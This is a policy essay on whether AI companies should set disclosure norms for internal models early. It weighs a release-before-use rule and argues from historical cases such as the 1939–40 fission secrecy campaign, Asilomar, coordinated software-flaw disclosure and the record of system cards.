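However, releasing a model and using it internally carry different dangers. Releasing Mythos Preview was dangerous mainly because attackers could use it to break into other people's computers, which Anthropic's researchers were unlikely to do. Under Brinton's rule, the company would have had to keep a valuable model out of its research or release it before the flaws were repaired. Competitive pressure would push some companies towards release, so the rule could put dangerous models on sale sooner.

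Safety research is another difficulty. A company has to use an unreleased model to test it, study its faults and improve its safeguards, and this work is hard to separate from research that makes models more capable. An exemption for safety work would be necessary but easy to apply too broadly. The rule would also need to define "released". Anthropic sells the same underlying model with different safeguards under the names Fable and Mythos, and its researchers might want a version without safeguards. It is unclear whether Fable's public release would make that version acceptable under the rule.

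Giving everyone the same model also wouldn't give everyone the same abilities. Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, guesses that AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users do. The figure is rough, but a company that can set thousands of agents to work on one problem will discover things that a customer with the same model cannot. The rule wouldn't prevent theft either, because the weights would exist from the end of training whether or not researchers were allowed to use them.

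A narrower rule would keep most of the benefit. Before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, a company would have to give evaluators or a regulator its test results and time to examine the model, and tell the public that the model existed. It would not have to put the model on sale. This resembles the 60-to-90-day wait Dario Amodei has proposed, with a definite task for outsiders to complete during it. Enforcing the rule would still require someone inside the company who could see which models the researchers were using.

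## Should disclosure norms be set early?

Companies are forming disclosure habits for internal models before norms are settled. Norms for released models were at a similar stage around 2020, when several researchers argued that the field should agree on what to disclose while only a few companies had anything to disclose.

On 14 October 2020, researchers from OpenAI, Stanford and other universities met to discuss GPT-3. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) summarises the discussion without naming the speakers. Participants suggested that the leading developers might have only six to nine months before others could reproduce their results. They widely agreed that those developers should use their lead to set norms, because few organisations had such models yet and copying them would get easier.

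Time to set norms early was already running out, since DeepMind finished its Gopher language model two months after the meeting. Participants also did not settle what the norms should be, including who should get access to such models and which tests could show that one was safe. Two of the summary's four writers worked at the time for OpenAI, which stood to gain from setting the rules.

In *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2019) called for shared principles on when to hold research back. She found that only a few of the many AI ethics guidelines from governments, companies and professional bodies accepted limited release in some cases. She wanted researchers to agree on principles before hard cases arose, because market and political pressure favours immediate, concrete benefits over diffuse risks. The factors she listed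 included how permanent a harm would be, whether its victims would learn of it, and what people would lose if the research stayed private.

Crootof expected norms to grow through argument. A developer that withholds something can still say what its system does and why it is holding back. Outsiders can then criticise weak reasons, and each dispute makes the norm clearer. She thought this had begun with GPT-2. Hugging Face limited the release of a chatbot, the makers of Grover decided against releasing a large version, and AI21 Labs released a model no bigger than those already public. These examples show that one company's conduct can influence others within months, but they give little indication of how long the influence lasts.

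In 2022 Liang and colleagues gave a different reason for acting early. They thought the models of 2027 might be unrecognisable, so a rule based on forecasts would soon be out of date. They proposed a review board because a fair procedure for making decisions could keep working as the models changed. Their argument is sound, but a procedure still needs developers to take part, and developers already disagreed widely about how to release models. Meta and the volunteer group EleutherAI favoured broad release, OpenAI sold access through an interface, and Google and DeepMind published papers about their largest models without releasing them.

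### The Collingridge dilemma

The technology scholar David Collingridge described the general problem in 1980, in a statement quoted by Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. People can still control a technology early in its life, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, control "has become costly and slow".

A technology becomes difficult to control because people come to depend on it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, describes how businesses and users build their plans around a product and then defend it. Countries put millions of polluting cars on the road before they began to clean them up. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) adds that when harm spreads quickly through a connected system, a well-informed response may come too late, while an earlier one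 based on poor information might have worked.

The dilemma is real but often manageable. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews about forty years of experience and finds that societies have done best when they already understood how the harm arose, when they could build precautions into equipment and routines, and when the risk came from research instead of a product in wide use. They have done worst with broad, loosely defined abilities and with harms that depend on how people behave. A language model on general release presents both problems. An unreleased model is closer to a research risk, since a few companies hold it at a small number of sites. By this account, models should be easier to govern before release than after.

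Collingridge's remedy was to make decisions that people could correct later, by keeping several technical options open and avoiding dependence on a few very large systems. Disclosure norms suit this advice better than most early rules because the dilemma comes from a lack of knowledge, which disclosure helps to supply. A duty to report what a model can do doesn't require anyone to know in advance which ability will prove dangerous.

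### How long an early norm matters

Early norms can outlast the people who set them, partly through habit. Crootof notes that leading figures in machine learning deliberately created the field's custom of sharing results, and researchers trained in it expect to publish. A practice can also become a template for law. California's required safety frameworks and model reports resemble documents that companies were already publishing, and New York copied most of California's act. Finally, staff and investors may join a company because of what it has promised. Critics of Anthropic still hold it to an impression they believe its leaders gave years ago about "second-best" models, although the company's releases show how weak such expectations can be.

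Persistence is not enough for long-term influence. If the same norm would have arisen a year later anyway, its early supporters gained only a year. Suppose that an early norm would last L years on average, and that without it a similar norm would have appeared after W years on average. If each event is equally likely in every year, the early norm makes a difference until the first of them happens, which takes an average of

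L × W ÷ (L + W) years

| Early norm lasts (L) | Similar norm would otherwise appear after (W) | Average time for which it makes a difference |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 50 years | 25 years |
| 50 years | 2 years | 1.9 years |
| 3 years | 50 years | 2.8 years |
| 3 years | 2 years | 1.2 years |

The figures are invented, but the result can never exceed the smaller of L and W. A norm therefore achieves little if it soon collapses or if it would have been adopted anyway.

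The formula leaves out two things. First, an early norm may shape the content of whatever replaces it, so its influence can outlast it. Second, a norm that lasts three years could affect the very long run if AI that could escape human control arrives during that time. If superintelligence may be as close as Christiano thinks, the norms in force now matter more than their expected duration suggests.

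### The case against early rules

People who set rules early may aim at the wrong danger. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a book on AI governance, mentions that some early attempts to regulate cyberspace went too far. Forecasts about language models have had a similar problem. OpenAI held back GPT-2 because it feared fake news, impersonation and abuse, and when participants in the 2020 workshop discussed harm, they talked mainly about disinformation, bias and jobs. By 2026 the most urgent restrictions concerned hacking. A testing standard written in 2020 might have required careful measurement of fake news without covering software flaws.

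Early rules also tend to suit the companies that already exist. Large developers can afford long tests and legal teams, and they already have models to protect. Crootof acknowledged that closed publication favours large institutions over small ones. She thought sharing with trusted outsiders reduced the problem, though the developer usually chooses whom to trust.

A third danger is false confidence. Governments introduced technology assessments and environmental impact assessments to guide decisions before harm occurred. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, these assessments rarely met that aim, and some became largely procedural. A system card could fail in the same way if a company fills it in from habit and the public takes its existence as proof of safety.

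These objections apply most to detailed or permanent rules, and less to a general duty to report, which can be revised as the risks change. Waiting also doesn't help smaller companies much, since large ones will set the norms if nobody else does.

### When the short run and the long run disagree

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Nick Bostrom asked whether AI developers should share their code and research freely. His answer depended on the period he considered.

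He thought almost any increase in openness was desirable in the near term. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so sharing it spreads useful methods quickly. He expected the economic benefits to outweigh harms such as military use, but he was less sure about the medium term, when companies that could not profit from their ideas might invest less in research.

The main long-term effect of openness could be harmful. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, and the race to build superintelligence becomes closer. If making a finished system safe takes another six months, a developer with a year's lead can do the work and stay ahead, but one with a month's lead would have to let a less careful rival overtake it. The same problem arises if safety measures make the system much slower. Bostrom liked that openness makes a small group less likely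 to monopolise the benefits, but he judged that closer competition would increase existential risk overall.

The answer depends partly on whose interests count. Almost 1% of the people alive die each year, so someone who gives priority to existing people has reason to want the benefits of advanced AI soon. Someone who values future generations equally should care much more about whether humanity survives the transition than about how soon it comes.

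Bostrom considered openness about safety techniques clearly good, as long as it didn't reveal too much else, and generally welcomed openness about a developer's goals. He saw openness about capabilities as mixed, because it would help society prepare and help a government see when and where to step in, but might also intensify the race. This supports separate norms for capability results and model details, since a single norm of "openness" would cover information with opposite long-run effects.

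A norm's persistence can be good or bad. Bostrom thought a culture of sharing might become hard to abandon, which would keep later races close. But a lasting commitment to share the benefits of AI would give competitors less reason to hurry. A developer could start open and close later to try to get the advantages of both, but Bostrom pointed out that nobody can rely on a promise of openness that the developer is free to withdraw.

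OpenAI's early leaders had something like this plan in mind. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, wrote in an early email quoted by Willison (2024) that it would make sense to "start being less open" as advanced AI came closer. He said sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". Outsiders had taken the company's name as a commitment to openness, but its early openness did not reliably predict its later conduct.

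In a 1989 essay discussed in *thoughts on the weapon of openness*, the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Bostrom about effects over time, arguing that secrecy may tempt a country in the short term but leaves it with worse technology than its adversaries in the long term. Both can be right if long-term progress is valuable in most technologies and dangerous in a few. Neither argument justifies assuming that a norm with good early results will keep producing them.

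### Physicists and fission, 1939–40

The physicist Leo Szilard tried to set a norm of secrecy before there was anything definite to hide. In 1935, four years before physicists learned that uranium atoms could split, he proposed that scientists in a few countries share dangerous nuclear results only among themselves. He predicted that action would seem "premature" to many people until it was too late. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* recounts that Britain's leading physicists were unenthusiastic about the idea and thought the chain reaction he imagined was unworkable, which was true of the versions he was then considering.

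In early 1939 physicists were trying to learn whether a splitting uranium atom releases enough neutrons to split others, which would make a chain reaction and perhaps a bomb possible. Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a group in Paris, suggesting that they might need to withhold results and promising a cable if the Americans agreed on a plan. No cable came for weeks, and on 16 March Joliot's group published its finding that fission releases neutrons. Szilard and his allies still won support from physicists in the United States and Britain for delaying further papers. They proposed that journals record the date of each paper without printing the paper itself, so that nobody would lose credit.

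Joliot refused on 7 April. The US government's official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, attributes the refusal to one American letter that appeared before everyone had joined the agreement. Weart found that the French also refused because they believed in open science, thought a bomb was many years away, doubted that every laboratory would keep to the pact, and feared losing credit and money to rivals. An inaccurate news release had already credited Americans with the French discovery. On 22 April the French published an estimate of the number of neutrons, which prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments.

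A second attempt to restrict publication on fission succeeded in 1940, after war had begun. Szilard and a colleague persuaded the American physicist Gregory Breit, who asked journal editors to send papers on fission to his committee before printing them. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on the subject, with no government involvement. Breit promised authors that their work would eventually appear with its original date. After the war, the journal editor John Tate published the papers on the discovery of plutonium (APS News, 2024).

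Secrecy may have had one large effect. At Szilard's urging, Enrico Fermi's group withheld a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and so suited a reactor. German scientists wrongly concluded from their own experiments that carbon would not work, and relied on a rare form of hydrogen that they never got enough of. But Katja Grace, whose work is summarised in MIRI's *New report* (2015), concluded that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project but may have made little difference, because the project fell far behind for other reasons.

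The early campaign failed because one laboratory could defeat it, but it helped later efforts. Breit acted partly because of long conversations with Szilard, and the 1940 plan resembled the one that Joliot had rejected. The difference was that the war gave reluctant scientists a reason to comply.

The comparison with AI has limits. Few laboratories could do the crucial fission experiments, most important American papers passed through one editor, and a project could change direction because of a single number. Physicists also wanted to publish, so the norm had to restrain them from doing so. AI companies often prefer to keep their methods private, and the fission case provides no evidence that a norm can make them disclose. Ord (2022) suggests treating the history of the bomb as an account of a similar situation, which can offer hints but not a guide to follow.

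### Asilomar, 1975

Biologists had more success with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. In July 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg asked scientists to pause some of these experiments, and everyone did. About seven months later an international meeting at Asilomar in California ended the pause and recommended safety rules.

The rules were strict and explicitly temporary. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out four levels of containment, from ordinary laboratory hygiene to sealed buildings with air locks. They advised against a few experiments altogether, such as copying toxin genes. Protection would be greatest at the start and change as knowledge improved, with annual meetings to reassess the risks.

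The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines in 1976, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia. Scientists had to follow them to get NIH money, while companies followed them voluntarily (Grace, 2015, *The Asilomar Conference*). The NIH relaxed the guidelines over the years, and by 2015 they placed few limits on research.

The hazards feared at Asilomar turned out to be close to non-existent. The caution may still have been reasonable, because a small chance of disaster can justify temporary restrictions. Asilomar also improved laboratory safety generally, which was useful whatever the risk of recombinant DNA. But David Baltimore, one of the organisers, thought worry about engineered weapons had probably drawn attention away from natural germs, which remained more effective as weapons. This supports the objection that an early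 norm can focus on the wrong danger.

The organisers excluded military and social questions from the meeting. Shobita Parthasarathy, whose critique appears in the Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025), suggests that the meeting may have made it harder for scientists to take the wider public's concerns seriously. In a 2025 article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, Hurlbut argues that Asilomar's real legacy is the idea that scientists should regulate themselves. If so, that idea outlasted the carefully written rules, which faded as planned, even though it was the least examined part of the norm.

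Asilomar is weaker evidence for acting far in advance than its reputation suggests. Grace found no sign that the participants prepared for dangers 15 years away. They were dealing with experiments they already wanted to do. The rules also governed how scientists did experiments and did not restrict what they published.

Asilomar's success is hard to repeat because much of the field then depended on one funder, and no practical applications yet existed. The microbiologist Michael Imperiale told Michigan Public (2025) that very few people did such work in 1975, so it was possible to keep things "under control". AI has more money at stake, and no funder can make the leading companies comply.

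### Coordinated disclosure of software flaws

The norm for disclosing software flaws developed later in the life of its technology. After a program called the Morris worm disrupted the early internet in 1988, the US government funded a centre at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate responses to such attacks. Researchers often complained that software makers ignored private reports, and some published flaws immediately to force a fix. Software makers replied that this helped attackers.

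The two sides gradually settled on deadlines. In 2000 the Carnegie Mellon centre began publishing flaws 45 days after a report, whether or not the maker had fixed them. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for flaws in many companies' products, adopted a 90-day limit in 2014. Anthropic's 135-day rule for the flaws that Mythos Preview found follows the same practice.

The norm has lasted because both sides gain from it. The maker gets time to fix the flaw, the researcher gets credit, and the threat of publication discourages delay. The norm took more than a decade of conflict to develop, which counts against the view that a field must set its norms early or lose the chance. But attackers exploited many flaws during those years, and a society could not accept the same trial and error if a single mistake might be catastrophic.

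Outsiders can also put pressure on software makers by finding a flaw and publishing it without permission. AI developers mostly escape this pressure because only they know what an unreleased model can do, unless they let someone else examine it. Guaranteed access and a right to publish after a deadline would put an evaluator in a position closer to a security researcher's.

### Which language model norms lasted?

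Seven years of practice offer a limited test of whether early norms persist.

| Practice | Early example | Position in December 2026 | Commercial effect | Legal support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System cards | A short "model card" for GPT-2 in 2019 | Normal at the leading companies, and far longer | Advertises good results but exposes bad ones | California requires similar reports; New York will from 2027 |
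| Staged access | GPT-2 in 2019 | Common for the most sensitive abilities, with stages based on users instead of model size | Keeps the weights private but delays sales | A voluntary federal framework |
| Publishing model details | The GPT-3 paper in 2020 | Rare at the leading companies | Helps competitors | The EU requires them, but only for regulators |
| An independent review board | The 2022 proposal | No developer seems to have adopted it | Gives outsiders influence over access | None |

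Publishing methods was the oldest of these norms, and its failure is the clearest. It had wide support among researchers, many of whom chose employers who allowed it. The leading companies still abandoned it, as Cottier had forecast, once competition made publishing a disadvantage. OpenAI did so with GPT-4, less than three years after describing GPT-3 in detail.

Commercial interest also helps explain why controlled access survived. Of the policies that Liang and colleagues described in 2022, only OpenAI's paid interface brought in revenue while keeping the weights private. Google and Anthropic now sell access the same way. They would probably have done so even if nobody had argued for structured access on safety grounds, so early advocacy deserves little credit for the interface itself.

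OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 may deserve more credit for restrictions that lose money than for other restrictions. Anthropic gave up sales by keeping Mythos Preview off the market. Two of its founders, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, worked at OpenAI during the GPT-2 release and may have brought the idea with them. That is plausible, but the model's danger could have led any careful company to the same decision.

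System cards have a similar mix of causes. Companies would publish impressive scores even without a norm, because scores attract customers. They have much less reason to report on deception, failed safeguards and their models' help with weapons. Researchers who pressed for such reporting probably influenced what the cards contain more than whether they exist.

The practice began before California's act took effect in January 2026, so the law can't explain its origin, but it may explain why the practice continues. The late and missing cards of 2025 suggest that the voluntary norm was already weakening when California made timely reports compulsory. By then, legislators had several years of examples to copy. Without those examples, they might have written a different requirement, as the EU did when it concentrated on confidential technical documents. Competition had ended the norm of publishing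 model details, and the EU's law partly restored it by giving officials the details that companies no longer publish.

The record covers few companies and only seven years, so it can't show what will last for decades. But it suggests that companies will find it hard to keep reporting on internal models voluntarily. Such reports bring in no customers and may help rivals, so they are more like model details than system cards. Early voluntary examples would still help legislators decide what to require, as they did in California.
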